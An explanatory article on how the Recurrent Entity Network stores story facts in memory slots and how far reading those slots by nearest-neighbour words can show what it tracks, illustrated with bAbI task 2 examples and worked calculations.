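# Reading a neural memory's stored world state by nearest-neighbour words: what the method can and cannot show

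## How does a neural network keep track of a story in memory slots?

The Recurrent Entity Network, or EntNet, is a neural network that reads a short story one sentence at a time and stores what it has read in a small, fixed number of memory vectors called slots. Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, designed it to follow the story's world state, meaning the facts that hold at a given point, such as who is in which room and who carries what. Each slot is a list of at most a hundred or so numbers, and a person can't tell which facts it holds by looking at them. The researchers therefore compared every slot with the vectors for all the words in the vocabulary and printed the nearest words. In their example, the nearest word to a person's or an object's slot was the room where that person or object was.

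Researchers now read the internal vectors of much larger language models as words in a similar way. How much such a list of words can show about a memory depends on how the network stores and retrieves facts, and EntNet is small enough that a few equations describe both.

### Stories with a known world state

The stories come from bAbI, a collection of 20 question-answering tasks generated by a program resembling an old text adventure game (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015, *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*). The program moves characters around a simulated world and writes out each event as a plain English sentence. A typical task has four people, six places and three objects, and the whole vocabulary is about 150 words. The wording varies a little (the command *get* may come out as "picked up", "got", "grabbed" or "took"), but there is no noise. The program always holds the true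 state of its world, so it can compute the right answer to any question it generates, usually a single word.

In task 1, a single sentence is enough to tell where a person is. Task 2 requires two supporting facts. For example, a story says that John is in the playground and that John picked up the football. A reader asked where the football is has to combine these facts to answer "playground", because no sentence gives the football's location. Other sentences, such as one about Bob going to the kitchen, are irrelevant. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (Liu, 2026), which uses the same stories to study language models, reports that task 2 stories average roughly 22 sentences, with a maximum of 88.

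Liu also writes down the bookkeeping that such a story demands. Let $O_t$ be the location of an object after sentence $t$, $H_t$ the person holding it, and $P_{p,t}$ the location of person $p$. Then

$$O_t = \begin{cases} P_{H_t,\,t} & \text{if somebody holds the object} \\ O_{t-1} & \text{if nobody does} \end{cases}$$

A held object is wherever its holder is, and an object on the floor stays where it is. Given the correct holders and locations of people, this rule reproduced every object location in Liu's 1,200 test stories. Held objects are the difficult case for a neural network because a sentence like "Mary went to the garden" changes the location of everything Mary is carrying without mentioning any of it.

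### Words as vectors

EntNet represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns during training. Almost everything it does afterwards consists of comparing such lists, and the basic comparison is the dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results,

$$a \cdot b = \sum_i a_i b_i .$$

The dot product is large when two vectors have large values in the same places, zero when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. It also grows with the length of the vectors (the length $\lVert a \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and for comparing meanings that is a nuisance. Dividing by both lengths removes it and gives the cosine similarity,

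$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert},$$

which runs from 1 for vectors pointing the same way, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example that can be checked by hand. They represent a word by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it in Wikipedia, so "information" is (5, 3982, 3325), "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670) and "cherry" is (442, 8, 2). The cosine between "digital" and "information" is 0.996, even though the vector for "digital" is less than half as long, while the cosine between "cherry" and "information" is 0.018. Learned embeddings are compared the same way, but their individual entries have no clear interpretation.

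EntNet keeps the vector in each slot at length 1, so only its direction can change. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 equals the cosine of the angle between them.

### What happens when a sentence arrives

The network first turns the sentence into a single vector. If the words of sentence $t$ have embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_k$, the sentence vector is

$$s_t = \sum_i f_i \odot e_i ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry and $f_i$ is a vector of weights for the $i$-th position in a sentence. The network learns these weights and applies the same ones to every sentence. They all start at 1, which makes $s_t$ a plain sum of the word embeddings, known as a bag of words. A plain sum throws away word order, so it cannot separate "What is the bedroom north of?" from a question that asks what lies north of the bedroom, and bAbI contains both. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues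 (2015), in *End-To-End Memory Networks*, had already found that weighting words by position clearly helped on four bAbI tasks where order matters.

Then come the slots. Slot $j$ consists of two vectors: its content $h_j$, which the network rewrites as the story goes on, and its key $w_j$, which changes during training but stays fixed while the network reads. At the start of a story the content is a copy of the key. For bAbI, Henaff and colleagues used 20 slots of 100 numbers each. Every time a sentence arrives, each slot goes through the same four steps:

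$$g_j \leftarrow \sigma(s_t \cdot h_j + s_t \cdot w_j)$$

$$\tilde h_j \leftarrow \phi(U h_j + V w_j + W s_t)$$

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + g_j\, \tilde h_j$$

$$h_j \leftarrow \frac{h_j}{\lVert h_j \rVert}$$

The first line computes the gate $g_j$, a number that sets how strongly this sentence can change this slot. The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Its input has two terms, both dot products. The key term $s_t \cdot w_j$ is large when the sentence matches the slot's fixed key, and the content term $s_t \cdot h_j$ is large when the sentence matches the slot's current content. If either term is large enough, the gate opens.

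The second line computes a candidate $\tilde h_j$, the possible new content for the slot. It combines the old content, the key and the new sentence using three learned matrices $U$, $V$ and $W$. The function $\phi$ is either the identity, which leaves its input unchanged, or a parametric ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a learned factor. All slots share the same matrices, which Henaff and colleagues think of as the laws of the story's world. Carrying works the same way for a football as for a carton of milk, so one set of matrices should serve both. The third line adds the candidate to the slot in proportion to the gate, and the fourth scales the result back to length 1.

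The gate in these equations has no constant term, and the sigmoid of zero is one half. A sentence unrelated to a slot, with a vector at right angles to both the slot's key and its content, therefore leaves the gate half open. To keep a slot untouched, training has to produce embeddings that give irrelevant sentences clearly negative dot products with the slot's key and content. The equations for each slot also don't include any other slot. The ball's slot can't read what Mary's slot contains, so whatever enters it has to come from the sentences themselves.

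### Keys, and why a slot can have a name

Nothing described so far reserves a slot for Mary or for the ball. In the ordinary version the keys are free, meaning that training sets them to whatever vectors help the network answer questions. Training may produce one slot per person, or it may spread the facts about one person across several slots. The slots are also unlabelled, so a researcher who inspects slot 7 has no label showing what it tracks.

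The researcher can instead tie the keys, fixing each one to the embedding of a chosen word. The chosen words might be all the names and nouns that another program has extracted from the text. The slot whose key is the embedding of "Mary" then responds to sentences containing "Mary" from the start, and a researcher can call it Mary's slot. Henaff and colleagues describe this as building prior knowledge into the model. Tied keys also allow a new name to have its own slot, even if it never occurred in training, as long as it has a sensible embedding. Henaff and colleagues used tied keys in the experiment where they read the slots as words, and free keys for their main scores.

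Tying fixes which sentences a slot responds to at first. It does not guarantee what the slot will contain later.

### How the ball gets to the garden

Henaff and colleagues explain the purpose of the two gate terms with a two-sentence story: "Mary picked up the ball. Mary went to the garden." Suppose Mary and the ball each have a slot.

The first sentence names both Mary and the ball, so the key terms open both gates. Mary's slot records that she is carrying the ball, and the ball's slot records that Mary is carrying it. The ball's slot vector now points partly in the direction of "Mary".

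When the second sentence arrives, Mary's key matches again and the network adds the garden to her slot. The ball's key doesn't match, because the word "ball" does not occur. But the ball's slot now contains some information about Mary, as does the sentence vector, and the dot product of the slot's content and the sentence vector is positive. This content term opens the ball's gate, and the candidate, which includes $W s_t$, adds the garden to the ball's slot, updating the ball's location.

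A toy calculation shows how much of each word ends up in the ball's slot. Suppose the embeddings of "Mary", "ball" and "garden" have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, we ignore all other words, and the candidate is the bare sentence vector ($U = V = 0$, with $W$ and $\phi$ both the identity). The slot starts as a copy of its key, the embedding of "ball". On the first sentence, both gate terms are 1, so the gate is $\sigma(2) = 0.88$. After rescaling, the slot's components are 0.91 for "ball" and 0.42 for "Mary". On the second sentence, the key term is 0 and the content term is 0.42, so the gate is $\sigma(0.42) = 0.60$. After rescaling again, the components are 0.69 for "Mary", 0.60 for "ball" and 0.40 for "garden".

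The mechanism works in principle, but in this toy example it barely distinguishes an object Mary holds from one she has never touched. A slot with no trace of Mary would have had a gate of 0.50 on the second sentence and would have stored nearly as much of "garden". Training has to widen the gap between the gates, which it can do by lengthening the embeddings and turning them away from one another.

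Henaff and colleagues present their trace as the behaviour they would like to see and expect a well-trained network to learn, and they print no gate values. Their example also uses the easier order of events, in which Mary picks up the ball before she walks into the garden. Suppose she walks into the garden first and picks up the ball there, which is the order in bAbI's own sample of task 2. The network then reads where Mary is before anything connects her with the ball, and the sentence that connects them doesn't name the garden. The equations allow at least two ways to handle this. The ball's slot might store a little of every movement sentence in case it matters later, or the answer might come from Mary's slot, which holds both the garden and the fact that she has the ball. The network got only 0.1% of task 2 questions wrong, so it had some way of handling such stories, but the error rate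 doesn't show which.

*What do Entity-Centric Models Learn?* (Aina, Silberer and colleagues, 2019) provides direct evidence that a model designed around entities may not learn what its designers intended. The study adapted EntNet to dialogue from the television series *Friends*, where the task was to identify which character a word such as "she" or "you" refers to. On a score that counts rare characters as heavily as common ones, EntNet reached 52.5, against 34.4 for an ordinary recurrent network of the same size. But a variant whose memory never changed during reading scored 49.6, which was not significantly different from EntNet. An important part of the advantage came from a feature both models shared. They used one vector for a character as speaker and as the person spoken about, which makes "I" easy to resolve. Aina and colleagues concluded that the models "do not really build entity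 representations". The finding does not carry over directly to Mary and the ball, because their version of EntNet differs from the original in several ways (for one, it uses the gates themselves as answers) and real dialogue is far messier than bAbI. It is still a good reason to treat the trace above as a hypothesis about a trained network.

### Forgetting by rescaling

When Mary moves from the garden to the kitchen, EntNet has to erase the garden as her stored location. It has no separate operation for erasing, so much of this happens in the rescaling step.

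For example, a slot with two entries might hold (1, 0), which stands for the old location. When a sentence arrives, the gate is fully open and the candidate is (0, 1), the new location. Adding the candidate to the slot gives (1, 1), and dividing by the length, $\sqrt{2}$, gives (0.71, 0.71). The cosine between the slot and its old content falls from 1 to 0.71. If the same update is repeated, the slot becomes (0.38, 0.92) and the cosine falls to 0.38. With a nearly closed gate, $g_j = 0.1$, the first update would have left the cosine at 0.995.

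Without the rescaling, the first entry would have stayed at 1, and the slot would have become a running total of everything it had taken in. A running total is wrong for tracking where people are, because it keeps their old locations. But Henaff and colleagues found that rescaling hurt performance on the Children's Book Test, where a model fills in a missing word from a passage of a children's book, so they removed it for that test. Guessing the most frequent candidate does well there, and the length of an unscaled slot preserves information about frequency.

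This kind of forgetting is imprecise. In the example, adding one new location at full strength leaves the old and new locations equally strong, so a single move does not by itself settle which room is current. The shrinking also applies to everything in the slot, so as the garden fades from the ball's slot, the link to Mary that caused the garden to be added fades too. The network can do better if training finds suitable matrices, since the term $U h_j$ gives the candidate access to the old content and could subtract an outdated room outright. A sentence like "Mary put down the ball" practically requires this kind of subtraction. The ball's slot should then keep the room and lose Mary, or the ball's stored location will continue to change when she moves.

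### Getting an answer out

When a question arrives, the network turns it into a vector $q$ and compares it with every slot:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot h_j}}{\sum_k e^{\,q \cdot h_k}}, \qquad u = \sum_j p_j h_j, \qquad y = R\,\phi(q + H u).$$

The first formula is a softmax, which turns the dot products into positive weights $p_j$ that add up to 1. The vector $u$ is the weighted average of the slots, so for "Where is the ball?" it should consist mostly of the ball's slot. The network multiplies $u$ by a learned matrix $H$, adds the question vector $q$, and applies $\phi$, the same kind of function as before. The decoder matrix $R$ has one row for each word in the vocabulary, and $y$ holds the dot product of each row with $\phi(q + Hu)$. The word with the highest score is the answer. The nearest-word readout leaves out the question and compares a single slot with the rows of $R$.

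Henaff and colleagues adapted this output stage from the memory network of Sukhbaatar and colleagues, but the two models store different things in memory. The older model keeps something like a transcript, with a separate vector for each of the last 50 sentences, and searches it up to three times once it has the question. EntNet has to work out the consequences of each sentence before it knows the question, and it searches its slots only once. Its slots are worth reading because, if the network has worked correctly, the ball's location is already stored somewhere in them before the question arrives.

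Training, however, scores only the answers. The error in an answer propagates back through the output stage, the slots and the sentence encoder, and adjusts all of them together. No label specifies where Mary is after sentence six or what her slot should contain, so any arrangement of the slots that produces right answers is acceptable.

### How well it worked

EntNet was the first model to solve all 20 bAbI tasks with 10,000 training examples per task, where solving a task means an error rate of at most 5%, the benchmark's usual standard. Its mean error was 0.5%. The best earlier model in the comparison failed one task and averaged 2.8%. Henaff and colleagues trained a separate network for each task ten times, from different random starting points, and kept the run that did best on held-out validation data, because results on some tasks varied a great deal between runs. The 0.5% therefore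 comes from the best of ten runs on each task, and a typical run would have done worse. A single network trained on all the tasks together failed five of them on average.

The network also did well on a task designed to test whether it could keep a world state up to date. Two agents turn and walk on a ten-by-ten grid, and at the end the network has to name the square each one is on. After training on sequences of up to 20 steps, it made no errors on sequences of 40 steps and erred 8% of the time on sequences of 80. These results would be hard to explain if it had only memorised the patterns in its training data.

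EntNet needed many training examples, though. With 1,000 per task instead of 10,000, it failed 15 of the 20 tasks, and its mean error of 29.6% was about twice that of the older memory network. On task 2, which involves carried objects, its error rose from 0.1% to 56.4%.

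## How are the nearest words of a memory slot computed?

The output stage that produces EntNet's answers can also turn a single slot into words, with almost no extra work. Henaff and colleagues trained a network on task 2 with tied keys, ran it over a story, and then did the following for each slot $j$:

1. Take the slot's content $h_j$ as it stands after the last sentence.
2. Multiply it by the output stage's matrix $H$ and apply the function $\phi$, which gives $v_j = \phi(H h_j)$.
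3. Compute the cosine similarity between $v_j$ and every row $r_i$ of the decoder matrix $R$.
4. Sort the words from the highest score to the lowest and read the top ones as the slot's content.

They printed the top two words for each slot, with their scores. Comparing 20 slots with 150 words takes 3,000 cosines, which are trivial to compute. The procedure also works before the story ends, so a researcher can repeat it after every sentence to see how the lists change.

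*Generating News Headlines with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used an earlier version of this idea, listing the words closest to the last hidden layer of a headline-writing network. At the word "and" in one article, the ten closest words included many of the preceding words, such as "died", and related words such as "death" and "toll". At the word "died", however, the ten closest words did not include "died". The network sometimes took several steps to encode a word, so the list could lag behind the text.

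### Why the slot passes through H and φ

Training compares the rows of $R$ with $\phi(q + Hu)$, not with raw slots. Here $q$ is the question vector and $u$ is the weighted average of the slots. The direction of the "kitchen" row therefore reliably represents the kitchen only in the space of $\phi(q + Hu)$. The slots are in a different space, where the gates and update equations operate, and $H$ is the learned map between the two.

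Suppose $H$ were a 90-degree rotation in two dimensions. A slot that is perfectly aligned with the "kitchen" row after the rotation is perpendicular to it before, so comparing the two without applying $H$ would give a score of 0 even though the slot stores "kitchen" perfectly.

The function $\phi$ usually matters less. If it is the identity, applying it changes nothing. If it is a parametric ReLU, the researcher has to apply it because training fitted the rows of $R$ to vectors that had passed through it. Henaff and colleagues start its learned factor at 1, which makes it the identity, and training then adjusts the factor.

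### Why output rows and not input embeddings

EntNet has two vectors for every word. It uses the input embedding to build the sentence vectors that update the slots, and the word's row of $R$ to score the word as a possible answer. Someone computing nearest words could easily compare a slot with the wrong vector.

Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, wrote out how training changes each kind of vector in a language model. Their rule for output rows applies to any network that turns dot products into probabilities with a softmax and learns from the correct word in the usual way. If the network's final internal vector is $v$ and it gives word $k$ the probability $p_k$, one training step changes that word's row to

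$$r_k \leftarrow \begin{cases} r_k + \eta\,(1-p_k)\,v & \text{if } k \text{ is the correct word} \\ r_k - \eta\,p_k\,v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. In EntNet, $v$ is $\phi(q + Hu)$. Each time "kitchen" is the correct answer, its row moves towards the vector the network has just produced, and all the other rows move away from it. After thousands of questions, the "kitchen" row should point roughly where the network's output vectors point when the answer is the kitchen. This history is what makes a small angle between $v_j$ and that row informative. An input embedding changes only when its word occurs in the text, and the error signal reaches it through all the layers in between.

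A model's input and output word vectors can end up almost unrelated. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured this in versions of the language models OLMo-1B and Pythia-2.8B that have separate input and output matrices. The average cosine between a token's input vector and its own output vector was 0.012 in OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Even with the best linear map from one matrix to the other, the averages reached only 0.574 and 0.518. Press and Wolf had earlier found that, in much smaller recurrent networks, the similarity between two words' input vectors correlated only weakly with the similarity between their output vectors (a rank correlation of 0.13 to 0.16). EntNet has a far smaller vocabulary, so these figures don't transfer to it directly, but nothing in its equations keeps its input and output vectors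 aligned either.

The choice also affects what kind of words the neighbours are. Mitra, Nalisnick and colleagues (2016), in *A Dual Embedding Space Model for Document Ranking*, trained word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, on search queries. Among the input vectors, the nearest neighbours of "yale" were "harvard" and "nyu", things of the same kind. When they compared the input vector of "yale" with the output vectors, they got "faculty" and "alumni", words that tend to occur with it.

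Comparing a slot with the input embeddings may still be worth trying, because with tied keys the slot starts as a copy of a word's input embedding, and every update adds something computed from the input embeddings of a sentence. In the toy calculation with Mary and the ball, which set $W$ to the identity and $U$ and $V$ to zero, the ball's slot contained the input embedding of "garden" itself, so this comparison would have found it. Trained matrices, however, can turn the content in any direction before it enters the slot, and then only the output rows have been trained for such a comparison.

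### How the readout differs from answering a question

A set of 2017 course slides on the work of Henaff and colleagues derives the readout from the answer formula, $y = R\,\phi(q + Hu)$. Dropping the query $q$ and replacing $u$ with a single entity's $h_j$ gives $y = R\,\phi(Hh_j)$. Dividing each entry of $y$ by the lengths of $\phi(Hh_j)$ and the corresponding row of $R$ gives the cosines.

| | Answering a question | Nearest-word readout |
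|---|---|---|
| Memory | weighted average of all slots, $u$ | one slot, $h_j$ |
| Question | added as $q$ | absent |
| Score | dot product | cosine similarity |
| Result | the top word | a ranked list for each slot |

The averaging makes a difference unless one slot gets nearly all the weight. Each slot has length 1, so its dot product with the question vector $q$ can't exceed the length of $q$. Suppose 19 of 20 slots are at right angles to $q$. If $q$ has length 1, the remaining slot gets a weight of at most $e/(e+19)$, or about 0.13. For a weight of 0.9, $q$ needs a length of about 5. Training can produce vectors that long, but the answer "garden" may also come from a blend of several slots. The readout takes one slot at a time, so it shows where a word is available but not which slots contributed to the answer.

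Leaving out the question has a less obvious effect. If $\phi$ is the identity, the score of word $i$ splits into two parts:

$$r_i \cdot (q + Hu) = r_i \cdot q + r_i \cdot Hu$$

The first part is the same whatever happened in the story. For a "where" question, it can raise the scores of all the rooms and lower those of all other words. The memory then only has to separate the right room from the other rooms. The readout has only the second part to work with, so a slot that supports correct answers every time could, in principle, lie closer to some verb than to any room. (With a parametric ReLU the split is not exact, because the question can push a negative entry above zero, where $\phi$ leaves it alone.)

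A dot product is the product of two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so the score depends on length. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020), in *Stolen Probability*, write language model scores in this form and note that if two words are at the same angle, the one with the longer vector gets the higher probability. The length of $v_j$ is the same for every word, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking within a slot. Only the lengths of the rows can make the dot-product and cosine rankings differ.

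### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose $\phi$ is the identity and a slot gives $\phi(Hh) = (1, 0.5)$. The vocabulary contains "kitchen" with row $(1, 0.4)$, "the" with row $(3, -1)$ and "garden" with row $(-1, 0.4)$.

The dot product with the slot's vector is $1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 1.2$ for "kitchen" and $1 \times 3 - 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$ for "the", so "the" ranks first. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors, which are 1.118 for the slot, 1.077 for "kitchen" and 3.162 for "the". This gives 0.997 for "kitchen" and 0.707 for "the", so "kitchen" ranks well ahead by cosine.

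If the question vector is $q = (0, 2)$ and all the attention falls on this slot, the sum is $(1, 2.5)$. The dot product is now 2.0 for "kitchen" and 0.5 for "the", so "kitchen" ranks above "the" without any division by length.

| Word | Row of $R$ | Dot product, slot only | Cosine, slot only | Dot product, question added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | (1, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.997 | 2.0 |
| the | (3, −1) | 2.5 | 0.707 | 0.5 |
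| garden | (−1, 0.4) | −0.8 | −0.664 | 0.0 |

"The" ranks first in the first comparison, by dot product, because its row is 2.9 times as long as the row for "kitchen". By Demeter and colleagues' inequality, a word with a longer row has the larger dot product when the ratio of the row lengths exceeds the inverse ratio of the cosines, here 0.997/0.707, or 1.41. If the row for "the" were less than 1.41 times as long as the row for "kitchen", "kitchen" would rank first by dot product as well as by cosine.

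The row for "garden" shows what the question and the memory each contribute. The question vector alone gives 0.8 to both "kitchen" and "garden" and −2 to "the", so it excludes "the" but doesn't separate the two rooms. Adding the slot's contribution puts "kitchen" first. Without the question, dividing by the lengths keeps "the" from ranking first. Adding the question and dividing by the lengths work for different reasons, and they may not agree in a trained network.

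Mitra and colleagues chose cosines over dot products because the length of a word2vec vector reflects how frequent the word is, and frequent words would otherwise have too much influence. The relationship between length and frequency varies from model to model. Demeter and colleagues associate rare words with short vectors. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with longer output vectors for the tokens the model is less likely to produce. Lopardo and colleagues found that, early in OLMo-1B's training, the length of output vectors increased with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then decreased. A ranking by raw dot product therefore favours some group of words in each of these models, but a researcher can't assume in advance which group.

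The network uses the row lengths when it answers, so ranking words by cosine, which ignores those lengths, can give a different order from the network's. The top word by cosine can even be one that the network could never give as an answer. Suppose "garden" is at $(1, 0)$ and three other words surround it at $(3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$ and $(-3, 0)$. No vector gives "garden" the highest dot product, yet a slot vector pointing along $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of exactly 1 with "garden" and 0.949 with the next closest words.

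Demeter and colleagues found many words enclosed in this way in small recurrent language models, and fewer as the vectors gained dimensions. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) checked two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and found none. EntNet has 100 dimensions for only about 150 words, so the problem probably never arises there.

### What the method needs

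A slot can be compared with words only if both lie in a shared vector space or a learned map puts them in one. In EntNet, training on answers produces this map as a by-product. The variant that Henaff and colleagues used for the Children's Book Test has no such map. It gives each of the ten candidate answers its own slot and uses the attention weights $p_j$ directly as the prediction, so it has no decoder matrix whose output rows could be compared with a slot.

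Where no such map exists, a researcher has to train one. *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge* (2019) describes this for a small version of the Neural Turing Machine, a network that reads and writes an external memory. Its memory had 128 slots of 20 numbers each, while the word vectors had 50 numbers, so a slot and a word could not be compared directly. For each role in a story, the researchers fitted a ridge regression (a linear map with a penalty on large weights) from all 2,560 numbers in the memory to the vector of the word that filled the role. They fitted it on 80 stories with known fillers. For each of the 20 remaining stories, they ranked all words by their cosine similarity to the predicted vector.

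The last step is the same as in EntNet, but the regression is a trained probe that depends on the correct fillers. The nearest-word readout uses only matrices that the network already has and needs no labels for what a slot should contain. A researcher still needs the true world state to check whether the words are right.

The facts also have to be single words, because $R$ has one row per word. "Garden" is a complete answer to where Mary is. But if her slot's top two words were "garden" and "football", a reader could not tell from the list whether she is carrying the football or has just put it down. What counts as a single word depends on the vocabulary. In the task with two agents on a grid, each of the 100 squares, such as (2,9), is one token with its own row, so the same procedure could identify an exact position. If the vocabulary had separate tokens for the two coordinates, the readout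 would have to recover them as two words, and the ranking would not show which coordinate was which.

Finally, interpreting the nearest words requires knowing which entity the slot represents. With free keys, a researcher has to guess this from the gates. *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* (2017) used a heatmap of gate values and concluded that block 13 "supposedly" stood for Sandra, since its gate opened at sentences with her name. The rooms were harder to identify because their gates opened more weakly and the information was probably spread over several slots.

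Tied keys give each slot a name, but someone has to choose the words. Mofakhami and Yavari, in *Reproduction of "Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks"*, note that the 2016 paper does not specify how it assigned the keys. They used a grammatical parser to pick up to 20 words per story, such as subjects and objects of prepositions. Their network got 19.6% of task 2 questions wrong, compared with 3.0% for the tied version of Henaff and colleagues, though the choice of keys may not be the only cause. Another reimplementation, *Recurrent Entity Networks* by siddk (2017), supports only random keys, so its slots have no names.

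Tying can also reduce accuracy. With the plain bag-of-words encoder that Henaff and colleagues used for the readout, tied keys raised the error on task 2 from 1.2% to 3.0%, an increase they did not consider significant. On task 16, which requires inferring a general rule from examples, the error rose from 0% to 46.5%.

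## What did the readout show in the story about the milk?

Henaff and colleagues printed the readout for one twelve-sentence story from task 2, which ends with the question "where is the milk?" (the answer is "garden"). They used the network with tied keys and the plain bag-of-words encoder to make the slots easier to interpret. The keys of the ten slots they show are the embeddings of the two objects, four people and four rooms that the story names.

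Ignoring word order does no harm here, because each sentence mentions one person and either one object or one room. Since no sentence mentions both an object and a room, the locations of the milk and the football have to be inferred. A person's location can be copied from the last sentence that mentions them with a room.

### The true state, sentence by sentence

The table follows the bookkeeping rule for held and unheld objects. A name in brackets means that person is carrying the object, and a dash means the object's location can't yet be determined from the story.

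| | Sentence | Mary | John | Sandra | Daniel | Milk | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mary got the milk there | – | – | – | – | – (Mary) | – |
| 2 | John moved to the bedroom | – | bedroom | – | – | – (Mary) | – |
| 3 | Sandra went back to the kitchen | – | bedroom | kitchen | – | – (Mary) | – |
| 4 | Mary travelled to the hallway | hallway | bedroom | kitchen | – | hallway (Mary) | – |
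| 5 | John got the football there | hallway | bedroom | kitchen | – | hallway (Mary) | bedroom (John) |
| 6 | John went to the hallway | hallway | hallway | kitchen | – | hallway (Mary) | hallway (John) |
| 7 | John put down the football | hallway | hallway | kitchen | – | hallway (Mary) | hallway |
| 8 | Mary went to the garden | garden | hallway | kitchen | – | garden (Mary) | hallway |
| 9 | John went to the kitchen | garden | kitchen | kitchen | – | garden (Mary) | hallway |
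| 10 | Sandra travelled to the hallway | garden | kitchen | hallway | – | garden (Mary) | hallway |
| 11 | Daniel went to the hallway | garden | kitchen | hallway | hallway | garden (Mary) | hallway |
| 12 | Mary discarded the milk | garden | kitchen | hallway | hallway | garden | hallway |

The milk moves twice, in sentences 4 and 8, though neither sentence mentions it. The football moves once, in sentence 6, and stays behind when John leaves for the kitchen.

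### What the slots held at the end

Henaff and colleagues ran the readout after sentence 12 and listed the two nearest words for each slot, with their cosines.

| Slot | True location | Nearest word | Second-nearest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| football | hallway | hallway (0.135) | dropped (0.056) |
| milk | garden | garden (0.111) | took (0.011) |
| John | kitchen | kitchen (0.501) | dropped (0.027) |
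| Mary | garden | garden (0.442) | took (0.034) |
| Sandra | hallway | hallway (0.394) | kitchen (0.121) |
| Daniel | hallway | hallway (0.689) | to (0.076) |
| bedroom | not applicable | hallway (0.367) | dropped (0.075) |
| kitchen | not applicable | kitchen (0.483) | Daniel (0.029) |
| garden | not applicable | garden (0.281) | where (0.026) |
| hallway | not applicable | hallway (0.475) | left (0.060) |

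The nearest word is the correct final location for all four people and both objects. Henaff and colleagues conclude that the network stored all of these locations correctly. In their view, the four room slots hold nothing useful or correct, most likely because task 2 never asks who is in a room.

Much simpler rules also do well on this story, which makes the readout's six out of six less impressive. Answering "hallway" every time gets three of the six right. Placing each person in the last room named in the same sentence as them gets all four people right. Adding the rule that an object is wherever the last person to handle it is now gets the milk right too, and fails only on the football, which it puts in the kitchen with John. So the evidence that the memory tracks a world state comes mostly from the two object slots.

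The milk's slot is the stronger case. No word except "garden" scored above 0.011, although the story mentions the garden only once, in sentence 8, and the hallway four times, twice after the garden. If the slot had simply absorbed a little of every sentence, which is a real worry when an unrelated sentence leaves the gate half open, "hallway" should have scored higher. Information can't pass between slots, and the two sentences that name the milk don't name the garden. So if the word reflects the story at all, it must have entered the milk's slot through "Mary went to the garden". Henaff and colleagues hoped the gate's content term would allow this kind of update for Mary and the ball.

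The milk's slot might lie slightly closer to "garden" than to other rooms in every story. Replacing "garden" with another room in sentence 8 and running the readout again would test this. If the nearest word changed to the new room, the slot would be tracking Mary's location. Henaff and colleagues report no such test. The cosine of 0.111 is also low, and hard to interpret without knowing the usual cosine for unrelated words.

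The football's slot is harder to interpret. It should have stopped following John after sentence 7, and "kitchen", where he went next, scores at most 0.056, which fits a network that has dropped the link between John and the football. But sentences 10 and 11 both name the hallway after John has left it, and "hallway" is also the nearest word to the bedroom's slot, where it clearly doesn't belong. The football's slot could be right because the network tracked the football or because "hallway" was the most common room.

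Each object's last move was also easy to track, because Mary was already carrying the milk when she walked into the garden, and John was already carrying the football when he walked into the hallway. Sentence 5, where John picks up the football in the bedroom, is harder. The word "bedroom" had appeared three sentences earlier, before anything connected John with the football. A readout taken after sentence 5 would have shown whether the football's slot contained "bedroom", but Henaff and colleagues printed only the final state.

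### The answer was there before the question

Neither the slot updates nor the readout uses the question, so "garden" was the nearest word to the milk's slot before the network had processed "where is the milk?".

This inference depends on the gate not using the question. *Question Dependent Recurrent Entity Network for Question Answering* changes the gate to $\sigma(s_t \cdot h_j + s_t \cdot w_j + s_t \cdot q)$, so that the question influences what the network stores while it reads. In that network, "garden" might appear in the milk's slot only because the question led the network to store it.

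Henaff and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that EntNet stores more than a specific question requires. The table supports this for the question about the milk. The answer depends only on Mary having carried the milk and where she took it, but the slots also contain the correct rooms for John, Sandra, Daniel and the football.

The network stored more than the question about the milk required, but perhaps no more than task 2 requires. It reads the story before it gets the question, so training rewards it for being ready for any question that can come up in task 2. These questions are about where objects are. In *bAbI tasks*, the code that generates the stories, the class for task 2 is called "WhereIsObject" and the one for task 1 "WhereIsActor". The question could just as easily have been about the football. The people matter indirectly, because any of them may be carrying an object or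 may pick one up in the next sentence. Even Daniel, who touches nothing in this story, could have picked up the football in sentence 13. The readout therefore doesn't show that the network builds a complete picture of the story regardless of what it is asked.

The table also doesn't show which slot produced the answer, since Henaff and colleagues don't print the attention weights for the milk story. Mary's slot also has "garden" as its nearest word, with a cosine four times as high as the milk's. The network may have answered from the milk's slot, from Mary's, or from a mixture of both.

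### What the second-nearest words might mean

Sandra was in the kitchen before she went to the hallway, and "kitchen" is the second-nearest word to her slot, at 0.121. The word could well be a remnant of her old location, because rescaling erases old content only gradually.

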